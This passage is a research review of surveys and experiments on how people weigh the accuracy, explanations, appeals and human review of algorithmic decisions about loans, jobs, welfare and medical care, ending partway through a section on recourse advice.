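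Few people ticked inaccuracy as a concern, but that is weak evidence that they don't mind errors. Ticking it meant predicting that the software would be inaccurate, and 46% expected the cancer tool to be more accurate than a doctor. People who expect that have no reason to tick the box, however much they care about a correct diagnosis. For both loans and welfare, about six in ten people ticked the concern that software will ignore individual circumstances, which is close to a fear that it will get their own case wrong.

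Discrimination between groups, which New York's hiring audits are meant to detect, comes last in all three columns. In fact, 44% of respondents thought loan software would be less likely to discriminate than bank staff, and 39% said the same about welfare software. The audits can still be useful, because discrimination can seriously harm a minority of applicants without most of the public noticing. The 2024 survey also didn't cover hiring.

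Opinions of the welfare tool also split along political lines, which the overall averages don't show. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, subtracted each person's rating of their concern about a tool from their rating of its benefits, for a score between −3 and +3. For the cancer tool, the most left-wing third of respondents averaged 1.3 and the most right-wing third 1.4. For the welfare tool, the averages were −0.6 and 0.2, so the two groups disagreed about whether it did more good than harm. Support for regulating AI was equally high in both groups.

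### Yes-or-no questions and lists

American surveys show how much the form of a question can change the answer. In May 2024, the polling organisation NORC surveyed 2,022 US adults for Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* reports that if an AI program had decided whether they would get a job interview, 83% of respondents would want to know what information about them it had used. The share was at least 75% in every demographic and political group. If some of that information was wrong, 91% would want a way to correct it.

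It is hard to think of a reason to answer no to either question. Consumer Reports also had an interest in the result, because it campaigns for laws that would give people both rights. It did publish the sample size and the scenario along with the percentages.

A larger survey followed in September and October 2025, when NORC questioned 4,073 US adults about AI in banking, lending and insurance for Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). NORC asked respondents what should happen if an AI system made an error that affected them, such as denying them a loan. This time they could choose several answers from a list. The most common choice was a human review (48%), followed by a clear explanation of what went wrong (47%), "any necessary corrections" (44%) and compensation (40%).

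More than half of Americans didn't select having the bank correct its mistake. It's more likely that they ticked the few items that caught their eye, or thought a human review already implies a correction, than that they didn't want one. The 91% and the 44% concern different situations, but most of the gap probably comes from the question format. Almost any right looks essential in a yes-or-no question, while a list can make people seem indifferent to things they would demand if they were refused a loan.

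The 2025 survey is unusual in offering recourse as a separate choice. Respondents imagined that a lender had refused them and ticked what they would want to know. They answered once for a decision made using AI and once for one made by people, in random order.

| Information wanted after a refusal | AI involved | People only |
|---|---|---|
| All the factors and how much each one mattered | 63% | 61% |
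| A more specific reason, such as "three late payments" | 49% | 50% |
| What I could do differently to get approved next time | 48% | 50% |
| A basic reason, such as "too much existing debt" | 35% | 37% |
| Just the decision | 5% | 6% |

More people wanted the full list of factors than wanted advice on getting approved. The list would also be more useful for contesting the decision. But respondents could choose both, so the 15-point gap doesn't mean that people would give up the advice to get the list. The two columns are nearly identical, which suggests that people want these things from lenders in general, largely regardless of whether AI is involved.

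Other questions in the survey let respondents choose at most three answers. When asked for the biggest risks of financial companies using AI, 45% chose errors, the most common answer, and only 28% chose decisions that are difficult to understand or challenge. This is nearly the reverse of the British result. The word "errors" may explain some of the difference, because it makes people think of a harm that could happen to them. Only 16% chose increased bias, although 75% said in a separate question that they were at least somewhat concerned about it.

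When a survey question that didn't mention AI asked people to choose up to three improvements they would like in financial services, only 26% chose more accurate calculations for things like loan approvals and fraud detection. More than 40% chose each of data security, lower costs and better customer service. Most people answering a survey are not waiting for a loan decision, and being able to get through to a call centre may well matter more to them in everyday life.

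Consumer Reports also asked what would increase people's trust in a financial company's use of AI. The option to opt out of AI decisions got 53%, independent audits 51%, a simple way to dispute or appeal a decision 50%, and public reporting of accuracy and bias tests 46%. These figures are too close to rank with confidence, but they show that people value audits about as much as appeals. The question didn't specify what an audit would measure. It could be a ratio of approval rates, which might have disappointed some of the 51%.

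### Borrowers, applicants, patients and claimants

Nearly all these respondents were members of the general public, and many had never heard of the systems they were asked about. In the 2024 UK survey, only 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether a borrower will repay, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. The researchers chose not to ask about personal experience of these tools, because people would probably struggle to say whether they had any.

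Borrowers are the easiest decision subjects to find in the surveys. In the 2025 American survey, 16% of respondents, or roughly 650 people, said that as far as they knew they had been through an automated credit decision. Of these, 37% felt generally positive about the experience and 34% generally negative. Only 20% of all respondents said they would be comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgage applications. These figures don't establish that people grow more comfortable with automated lending once they have tried it, because the 650 include approved applicants and Consumer Reports doesn't report the views of refused applicants separately. The survey also couldn't identify people whom a lender had scored without telling them.

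Actual job applicants are harder to find in these surveys. The Americans who wanted to know what information a hiring program had used were imagining that they had applied for a job. Slides by Modhvadia, also titled *How do people feel about AI?*, show that the 2022/23 UK survey covered AI in job applications but the 2024 survey dropped it. The researchers had cut the number of uses from 17 to eight so that everyone could answer every question. As a result, there is less survey evidence on hiring than on other uses, though hiring is the one use for which New York requires employers to publish audits.

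A much larger study, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI and 73% preferred doctors to lead the decision, even if either meant slightly less accuracy. The word "slightly" gave respondents some idea of how much accuracy they would lose, which the British question did not. But only 42% trusted AI to be accurate about how a patient would respond to treatment, and someone who doubts the AI's accuracy gives up little by choosing the explanation.

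Busch and colleagues found that 29% of the 199 patients in poor health had rather negative views of AI in medicine, compared with 5% of the 2,538 in very good health. Very ill people have the most to lose from a bad decision, so an average dominated by healthier people could easily fail to reflect what they want. Illness might also make people more negative about medicine in general, and the study can't separate that from negativity about AI in particular.

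The hospitals surveyed whichever patients they could reach, so the percentages aren't representative of patients in any of the 43 countries. The data are also from 2023, and senior author Keno Bressem said in a release on the German science news service idw that attitudes may have changed since then because language models have advanced so much. The team has begun a follow-up with the same questionnaire.

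Cancer patients give less one-sided answers when a study describes the alternatives. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviews nine studies that asked about care from AI alone, a doctor alone or both together. Most patients wanted a doctor who uses AI. Some were willing to trust AI alone, particularly when it was better at diagnosis, so accuracy does matter to at least some patients when they have reason to believe in it.

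Evidence from benefit claimants comes mainly from campaigners. Amnesty International's *Too much technology, not enough empathy* (2025), a report on digital systems in the UK's benefits service, draws on interviews with 783 people between October 2024 and January 2025. They may not all have been claimants, since the magazine Big Issue describes the participants in an earlier companion report as more than 700 claimants and advisers. In that companion report, 52% of claimants said it was difficult to get social security support, and 64% of welfare advisers said it was difficult to get information about Universal Credit.

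These figures describe the whole benefits system and don't measure how claimants feel about a model that flags them for fraud. They do point to a need that the other questionnaires don't cover. One claimant told Amnesty International that letters sent to their phone wouldn't open and that they couldn't afford a tablet. Even a clear explanation would have been useless to them if sent the same way. Amnesty wants systems to be explainable and optional, with an equally good alternative for people who can't use them. These are Amnesty's own demands, and it didn't ask claimants whether they would choose them over accuracy or faster payment.

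### Lower incomes and ethnic minorities

People on low incomes are more likely to depend on benefits or to need credit they can't easily get, so it is useful to look at their answers separately. The 2024 UK survey included extra respondents from households with £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size. Among people in this income group, 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public. For most of the eight uses, they also saw less benefit relative to their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills.

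Ethnicity has a less consistent effect. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59% overall. The survey included only 198 Black respondents, so sampling error alone could move that figure by about six points either way. Black respondents were also more likely than others to think that the concerns outweighed the benefits for most uses, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Asian respondents were more positive than others about most uses, so a combined average for minorities would not describe either group well.

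The Ada Lovelace Institute breaks down the answers to its question about accuracy versus explanation by age. People aged 18 to 34 most often wanted an explanation in some circumstances, while those aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to decide. The report doesn't break the answers down by income or ethnicity, so it doesn't show whether poorer or minority respondents value accuracy more or less than the rest of the public does.

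In the 2025 American survey, Black respondents were the most likely to prioritize reduced bias in financial services, at 32% compared with 20% of white respondents. Among people with household incomes below $30,000, 27% chose greater access to credit, compared with 10% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. People whom lenders regularly turn down may care more about getting a loan than about having the refusal explained.

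In the same survey, the lowest income group and Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to want some safeguards, which should worry anyone who designs them. Among the lowest income group, 37% thought companies should have to let independent organisations test their AI for bias, compared with 64% of the highest. After an error by an AI system, 43% of Black and 39% of Hispanic respondents wanted a human to review the decision, compared with 51% of white respondents. In the lowest income group, 26% said that nothing on the list would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI, compared with 10% of the highest. These respondents may doubt, from experience, that an audit or an appeal would do much for them. They may also have been less familiar with the terms, or less inclined to work through a long list. The answers don't show which explanation is right.

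## Experiments that make people choose between accuracy, explanation and review

Forced-choice experiments make people weigh features against each other, whereas a tick-list lets them ask for an explanation, an appeal and an accurate system all at once. The researcher describes two systems, each with some attractive and some unattractive features, and the participant has to pick one. She might, for example, give up the chance to appeal in order to get a system that makes fewer mistakes.

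A conjoint experiment repeats this choice many times, varying the features at random. Suppose job applicants choose between pairs of hiring systems that differ in whether applicants can appeal and whether the system wrongly rejects 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The table gives invented figures for how often they pick each kind of system, averaged over all the systems it was paired with.

| | Wrongly rejects 10% | Wrongly rejects 30% |
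|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 65% | 45% |
| No appeal | 55% | 35% |

On average, having an appeal increases how often applicants choose a system by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%. The lower error rate increases it by 20 points, from 40% to 60%.

Those 20 points measure the effect of reducing wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. If the choice had been between systems with rates of 10% and 12%, few applicants would have paid much attention to errors, and the same people would have seemed to care mainly about appeals. Much of the disagreement between published experiments comes from differences in the ranges they tested.

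### What job seekers would trade

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems they might be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. New York's audits leave out this false negative rate. The systems' other features also varied independently. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that job seekers chose a system.

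| Change | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human will review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
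| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The bias audit, which New York requires, ranked last. It still made a system more attractive, but less than half as much as a review of the applicant's own rejection did.

An explanation had about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points, and a human review about the same effect as cutting them by 11, assuming that each point counts equally. Wang and colleagues warn that differences between these effects are not exchange rates, and an average can hide opposite preferences. As a rough guide, though, dropping explanations would probably make an employer's system less attractive to applicants if doing so cut wrongful rejections from 12% to 10%, but more attractive if it cut them from 30% to 10%.

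The experiment also tested why applicants want an appeal. The value they placed on one hardly changed with the system's rate of wrongful rejections. If appeals overturned half of these rejections, they would rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10%, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. Applicants who wanted appeals only to reverse wrongful rejections should therefore value them about three times as much in the second case. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a change of less than five points across the range of error rates would be negligible, and the change for appeals met even a stricter three-point limit.

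They read this as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it conveys respect. But they accept that applicants may have doubted that appeals work well at a firm whose system errs so often, or taken the offer of an appeal as a hint that the true error rate was lower than stated. A more mundane explanation is that people making eight quick choices treat "available" as good and "not available" as bad, without doing any calculation. The result does count against the idea that applicants value an appeal by working out how many errors it would fix.

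Applicants' preference for human deciders is also hard to explain by error correction. When the AI screens first, no human reads the applications it rejects, so a qualified person it rejects is no better off than if it had decided alone. Applicants still valued this arrangement at 25.7 points, only three fewer than having a human decide every case. Either they valued human involvement for some other reason, or they didn't notice that no human would see their application if the AI rejected it.

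All of these choices were hypothetical, and the appeals were free and instant. Participants also had to choose one of the two systems, even if they would have refused both.

### Patients in Denmark, Singapore and the United States

Experiments on medical AI seem to give opposite answers. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), 1,027 adults in Denmark each chose 12 times among three systems that might diagnose or treat them in hospital, with "none of these" as a fourth option. Having a physician responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight given to the systems' features, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and the system's performance for only 6.6%.

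The shares come from scores that a statistical model assigns to each level of a feature. "No explanation available" scored −0.84 and an explanation as good as a physician's scored 1.11, a gap of about 1.94. The gap between the worst and best levels of performance was 0.59. The published percentages appear to use only the best level of each feature. The more usual method uses the whole gap, which would give explanation 25% and performance 7% and leave the order the same.

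In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the Danish questionnaire for 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility got 31.5% of the weight, explanation 27.7% and quality about 9%. Performance therefore got little weight in two quite different countries, but both studies used versions of the same questionnaire.

The systems in that questionnaire performed as well as a doctor, somewhat better or much better, so respondents never had to accept worse performance than a doctor's to get an explanation. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt them, and they say including them would probably have given performance more weight.

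*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an American experiment in which 3,000 adults imagined going to a clinic with a rash, which an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two possible visits six times. The AI could be worse than a general practitioner, about as good as one, about as good as a specialist, or better than a specialist. An AI better than a specialist raised the chance of choosing a visit by 32.5 percentage points compared with one worse than a general practitioner, the largest effect in the experiment. Having a clinician present raised it by 18.4 points, FDA approval by 11.1, and certification by a local hospital by 7.8.

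Of that 32.5 points, 19.1 came from replacing an AI that was worse than a general practitioner with one that was as good. Making the AI better than a specialist added only 13.4, which is less than the clinician's 18.4. So if the American study had started where the Danish one did, with an AI as good as an ordinary doctor, the clinician would probably have mattered more than performance there too. The two results are therefore much closer than the headlines suggest. The American study didn't offer explanations, however, so it can't show how much people would have valued them when a system was dangerous.

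### A slider between accuracy and explanation

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) made people choose between an accurate AI system and an explainable one. Their seven studies had 2,475 participants in the United States and the UK.

In the early studies, participants rated how important it was that an AI be explainable even if it performed accurately. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises pictures. To find out why the ratings differed, the researchers wrote four versions of each of five scenarios, including hiring decisions, insurance claims and vaccine allocation, varying the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was handing out. Higher stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and greater scarcity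 raised it by 0.49.

Another 261 people rated the importance of explanation for models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The average rating was at least 3.72 at every level and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. In the hiring experiment, the value of explanation also stayed about the same as errors became more common.

In Study 3B, 112 Americans traded accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Each did this for all four versions of the five scenarios. On average, they favoured accuracy. In Study 3C, 1,344 Americans each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, so that the contrast between versions would be less obvious. They also favoured accuracy.

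People preferred accuracy to explanation, but by less than the paper's title suggests. Judging by the reported test statistics, the average answer in both studies was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) from the midpoint, so a good many answers must have favoured explanation. Higher stakes and scarcity, which had made people value explanations more, now made them favour accuracy slightly more. On the usual scale, where 0.2 counts as a small effect, stakes had an effect of 0.12 in Study 3B and 0.06 in Study 3C, and scarcity had an effect of 0.09 and 0.03. Nussberger and colleagues call the later effects extremely small. When they repeated the study without mentioning that scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

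The slider also made accuracy easy to choose, because hardly anyone has a use for a system that is never right, even if it explains itself well. The instructions defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and the researchers concede that this wording may have favoured accuracy. The safer conclusion is that people won't accept a very inaccurate system for the sake of an explanation, rather than that they care little about explanations.

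### Human or algorithm

People also weigh accuracy against price and speed. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch analysed answers from 3,971 Americans who each imagined a decision about a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. The survey randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm, described how the two compared, and let the person switch to the other.

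When both error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. When the algorithm was either faster or cheaper, 65% chose the algorithm. When one decider had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate one. Over the whole experiment, 52% chose the algorithm. But the design favored the algorithm, which was sometimes cheaper or faster than the human and never more expensive or slower, so the 52% is a poor guide to what people would choose on equal terms.

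Bambauer and Risch's figures only partly support their conclusion that people are even more sensitive to cost than to accuracy. A better price multiplied the odds of choosing the algorithm by about 2.6, while moving its error rate from high to low multiplied them by about four. When the algorithm had the high error rate and the human the low one, a better price raised the share who chose the algorithm from 17% to 34%, so most people still chose the human. Price appears to matter more than accuracy mainly when the comparison starts from an unknown error rate. The savings were also hypothetical, and people would receive them only if the decision was in their favor.

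Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people who know nothing else lean towards a human out of self-interest, because they expect to be able to influence one. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also wanted to interact with the reviewer, to influence the result and to make sure the reviewer understood them. Marta could tell a bank employee about the repaid loan, and would naturally expect this to help.

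The job seekers in the hiring experiment knew that a human review was available, but not how it would be done. It could have meant a clerk spending ten seconds confirming the software's answer. In a 2022 study by Lyons and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. People may want a human reviewer largely because they assume the review will be done properly.

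### Why the survey and the experiments disagree

In the 2024 UK survey, only 8% said the most accurate decision mattered more than an explanation. But people favored accuracy on the slider, and among job seekers accuracy had more than twice the effect of an explanation. The table compares the options people could choose from.

| Study | Accuracy on offer | Human on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
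| UK survey, 2024 | Loss of accuracy not specified | Yes | 8% accuracy first, about 25% always explain |
| Nussberger and colleagues | From none to complete | No | Accuracy, by a modest margin |
| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a physician, or better | Yes | Explanation 27%, performance 7% |
| Toh and colleagues | As good as a doctor, or better | Yes | Explanation 28%, quality 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10% to 30% wrongly rejected | Yes | Accuracy 28.5 points, explanation 12.8 |
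| Bracic and colleagues | From worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | Yes | Performance 32.5 points, explanation not tested |

One possible reason is that the survey, unlike the slider, let people reject the computer altogether, and 37% chose the statement that humans should always decide. Human involvement mattered a lot to people wherever researchers offered it, so this option must have drawn some of them away from the other answers. But it doesn't explain why only 8% put accuracy first. Among the people who didn't choose this option, 13% put accuracy first and about 40% wanted an explanation every time. Accuracy would have been the most common choice only if most of those who chose the human had switched to it without that option, which seems unlikely for people who don't want a computer to decide at all.

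The size of the accuracy gain is a better explanation. Giving it as a number may help people think, but a number isn't essential, because the slider study and the Danish study both described accuracy in words and got opposite results. They differed in how bad the worst system could be. Accuracy mattered most where people might otherwise get a system that was often wrong, and least where every system was at least as good as a doctor. Both kinds of result occur in medicine, so the subject matter can't be the main cause.

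This also makes sense of the British answers. A respondent who imagined only a small loss of accuracy could choose the explanation in the survey and still move the slider towards accuracy, because the other end offered a useless system. The hospital patients' preference for explainable AI, even if it was slightly less accurate, is also consistent with this account. A direct test would ask randomly chosen groups the British question with a different loss of accuracy for each, say one extra mistake in 1,000 decisions for one group and one in ten for another. Without such a test, the account rests on comparing studies that also differ in country, date and wording.

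Country probably matters less than the choices people are offered. When Nussberger and colleagues asked Britons and Americans how important explanation was, their average ratings were almost identical (3.68 and 3.70). However, only Americans used the slider, so the two countries could still differ in how they make the trade-off.

Accuracy often doesn't conflict with explanation or review. A bank can show Marta the debts on her file without making its model less accurate, and a human can review a rejection whichever model produced it. In the hiring experiment, where a system could have both few errors and an explanation, applicants wanted both. This can't be why the survey and the slider gave different results, since participants in both were told to assume a conflict. But it does explain how the same person can call explanations very important and then give them up when a researcher tells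 her that she can't have accuracy as well.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that people answer differently when they imagine being the one refused. In an exploratory experiment, Nussberger and colleagues found no difference in how much participants valued explainability between those in the role of an affected patient and those in the role of the person responsible for the decision. In Denmark, people who had recently been in hospital or had a chronic illness weighted the features much as everyone else did. The job seekers were thinking about systems that would judge them and cared a great deal about both errors and procedure, but the experiment had no onlookers to compare them with.

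All these participants only imagined a refusal, and they chose before they knew any result, when a lower error rate improved everyone's chances. Once a bank has turned Marta down, a lower error rate can't improve her chances with that application, but an explanation or a review still might. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which fair procedure mattered most to people who had received a bad outcome, but their own experiment varied only how often the system erred.

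## Experiments on receiving an explanation, an appeal or a route to a different result

Other experiments begin after the decision. Researchers present the result of a loan or internship application, usually a rejection, and vary the explanation, appeal or advice that comes with it. Most of these studies record how fair people say the process was. A few record how well people can use the information, for example to spot a mistake, and the two kinds of findings sometimes conflict.

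### Explanations and perceived fairness

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested four kinds of explanation. In one case, an insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate.

| Kind of explanation | What Sarah might read |
|---|---|
| Influence of each factor | Plus and minus signs beside her age, mileage and other details |
| What would have changed the result | She would have qualified if at most 10% of her driving took place at night |
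| A similar case | Claire, a customer much like her, had an accident the following year |
| Group statistics | 29% of female drivers qualified |

In an online experiment, 325 people judged 12 cases of this sort. One group got no explanations, and each of the other four saw one kind throughout. With a few exceptions, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how fair people thought the process was or how deserved they thought the outcome was. In a second experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant apply unsuccessfully to four lenders or insurers, each giving a different kind of explanation. This time the kind mattered, and people consistently thought the explanation that cited a similar case was less fair than the one that stated what would have changed the result.

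Someone who gets one letter from one bank is more like the people in the first experiment, so banks probably can't make refusals seem much fairer just by changing the style of the explanation. The contrast also suggests that people in the choice experiments, who compare systems side by side, may give weight to differences they would hardly notice if they saw only one system.

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people as they worked through the cases. One participant thought it was fair to refuse a borrower because the explanation had offered him alternatives, such as asking for a smaller loan. Those alternatives gave no evidence that the refusal was correct.

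The amount of information may matter more than its style. For *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) asked 58 people about applicants whom a model had refused a home loan. One group saw only the facts that the model used. A second group also saw those facts ranked by importance, and a third saw all of this plus three changes that would have led to approval. The table gives each group's average ratings out of five.

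| Rating | Facts | Facts and ranking | Facts, ranking and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the information given | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.92 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

All three groups judged the same model, so trust rose by almost a point without any improvement in its decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues urge great caution because the sample was so small. The difference in procedural fairness was no longer clearly significant once they controlled for participants' gender. The study didn't test whether the people who trusted the model more were better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones.

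### Spotting a wrong decision

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, did test this in a much larger experiment, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). In it, 8,860 UK adults imagined being the applicant in five credit applications and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision, knowing that the lender's algorithm could make errors. They earned money for every correct answer.

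The algorithm had correctly accepted one applicant, correctly refused another and wrongly refused three. It made the first wrong refusal because its data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had. In the second, the algorithm relied entirely on the applicant's debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

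The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but didn't show how the algorithm had used it. The second showed only the factors the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The third combined these factors with the sources and averages, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of people who challenged each wrong refusal and how they felt about the information.

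| | Data list | Factors | Factors with data details | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false fact | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Said the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

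Nearly everyone caught the false fact, whichever explanation they received. This supports Huang and Grote's advice to let people check the record for clerical errors. The task was easier than Marta's would be, though, because participants had the applicant's true details on the same screen and knew they were looking for errors.

Flaws in the algorithm's reasoning were harder to catch, and more information about that reasoning made people worse at catching them. Adding the rule alone reduced the share who challenged reliance on one factor from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people who see the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense, but they didn't design the experiment to test this. Participants may also have taken the rule for the lender's policy, and an applicant who did so might reasonably think she had no grounds for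 a challenge. The researchers counted these refusals as wrong because they didn't match the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment, which participants couldn't check.

As people got worse at spotting these flaws, they became more satisfied with the information and more confident in their own judgement. People who saw how much each factor mattered, which most Americans told Consumer Reports they would want, felt better informed but let more bad decisions through. The experiment shows that a bank can't learn which explanation is most useful by asking customers which one they find sufficient. It doesn't show that explanations do more harm than good, because every participant received one.

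### Appeals and human oversight

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied explanation, human oversight and appeal separately. Each of the 267 participants read one version of a story in which a bank refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. Some learned how much each fact had counted and what would have led to approval, while others saw only which facts the bank had asked for. The algorithm either decided alone or passed uncertain cases to a bank employee. Some participants read that Kim could not appeal, and others that Kim could send new information to whoever had made the first decision, or ask a different person to decide again using the original information.

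In an experiment on loan decisions, an explanation led people to rate the information as fairer, and a right to appeal led them to rate the procedure as fairer. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to think the process fairer overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan (a house or a holiday) affected the ratings.

Differences between the studies may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the job seekers' strong preference for a human decider. The human they preferred made every decision, while Kim's bank employee saw only the doubtful ones. The job seekers also compared systems with and without a human, while Yurrita's participants each saw a single version. Yurrita's study could also have missed a small effect, because the researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized ones. The earlier studies that Yurrita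 and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, public employees thought a procedure fairer when a human and an algorithm shared the decision. Another, by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), found no such advantage.

Exploratory results suggest that human oversight may also make applicants see the process as less consistent and more open to bias, possibly because an employee who can make exceptions in an applicant's favor can also make them against the applicant.

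Nobody in this experiment appealed, so it measures the value of being told that an appeal is possible. Even then, participants could give poor ratings to Kim's chance to be heard and to influence the result. This fits Lyons, Miller and Velloso's finding that people want contact with the reviewer. A form for sending in new documents may not feel like being heard. In an earlier study by Vaccaro and others, none of the appeal designs made the process seem fairer.

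Before the main experiment, the team asked 58 other people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Nearly half (28) named the factors behind the decision or the weight given to them, and ten objected to the use of AI. The FCA's participants found it hardest to spot errors in how the algorithm used the facts, especially when they had a detailed explanation. An appeals process that relies on applicants to find such errors will therefore miss many of these errors.

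### Why the smallest change may not be the best advice

Most recourse methods look for the accepted profile nearest to the applicant's own, on the assumption that people will find small changes easier to accept and to carry out. One common measure of distance counts how many facts have to change. Another adds up the size of the changes, dividing each by a range so that facts with different units count on the same scale:

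distance = sum of (change in each fact ÷ range for that fact)

*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested this assumption on 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Participants sent their details to an imaginary lender, waited up to two weeks for its review and were refused. Each then received five plans for getting approved, based on those details. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

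The first answer, which the researchers describe as "accepting" the plan, had no detectable connection with distance. Very small changes could make people suspicious. One person, told to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of less than two, commented "Almost same" and gave the lowest rating. Another person gave the highest rating to a plan that included rising from ordinary employee to company president.

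Distance was better at predicting whether people would act. Their willingness to carry out changes fell as the changes grew, then stayed roughly level beyond a certain size, so distance was of little use for choosing between two demanding plans.

One reason is that distance is a poor measure of effort. In this study, working two more hours a day, giving up a side job and staying with an employer for another year or two could all have a distance of 0.20. A parent who has to collect a child from school might be unable to work the extra hours, and someone who gives up a side job might lose money she needs to repay the loan. The lender's data would not show either problem.

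The plans also left out the real reason for the refusal. The lender rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and all participants had asked for a third. The researchers omitted income so that people would respond to other changes. They based each plan on the profile of someone who earned a third more, for whom the same loan would have been exactly a quarter of income. So the refusal had nothing to do with the two hours of teleworking that one person doubted, or the promotion to president that another found convincing.

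This weakens the case against distance, because people might accept small changes more readily if the advice made sense. But it also shows that people can find an explanation reasonable when it leaves out the actual reason for the decision, so a high rating for "reasonable explanation" can't establish that the explanation was true.

If the lender can't tell which changes are hard for an applicant, it can ask her. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024), 30 people played refused loan applicants and adjusted the advice themselves. They could set limits, such as ruling out a move to another state or capping the rise in income. They could also give each fact a weight. A weight of two on income made any change in income count double when the system searched for the plan with the smallest weighted total of changes.

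Participants considered the plans they got with either option more feasible and satisfactory than fixed advice, though getting them took more mental effort. They found limits less frustrating than weights, and used the weights less when both were available. They found a useful plan in 55 of 60 attempts with limits alone, 54 with weights alone and 57 with both. Those results are too close to rank, but they suggest that asking people what they can't change may provide most of the benefit without making them put a number on every difficulty. The evidence is weak because 26 of the 30 participants were men, all came from one institution, and they judged whether a plan was "useful" by whether they liked it while playing the role of someone else.

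### Advice that people like and advice that works

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) measured whether people could use advice to get a better result. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student had ratings in four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course would raise one rating by a point. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so the counsellor had to get them accepted as quickly as possible. Participants earned a larger bonus for a faster plan.

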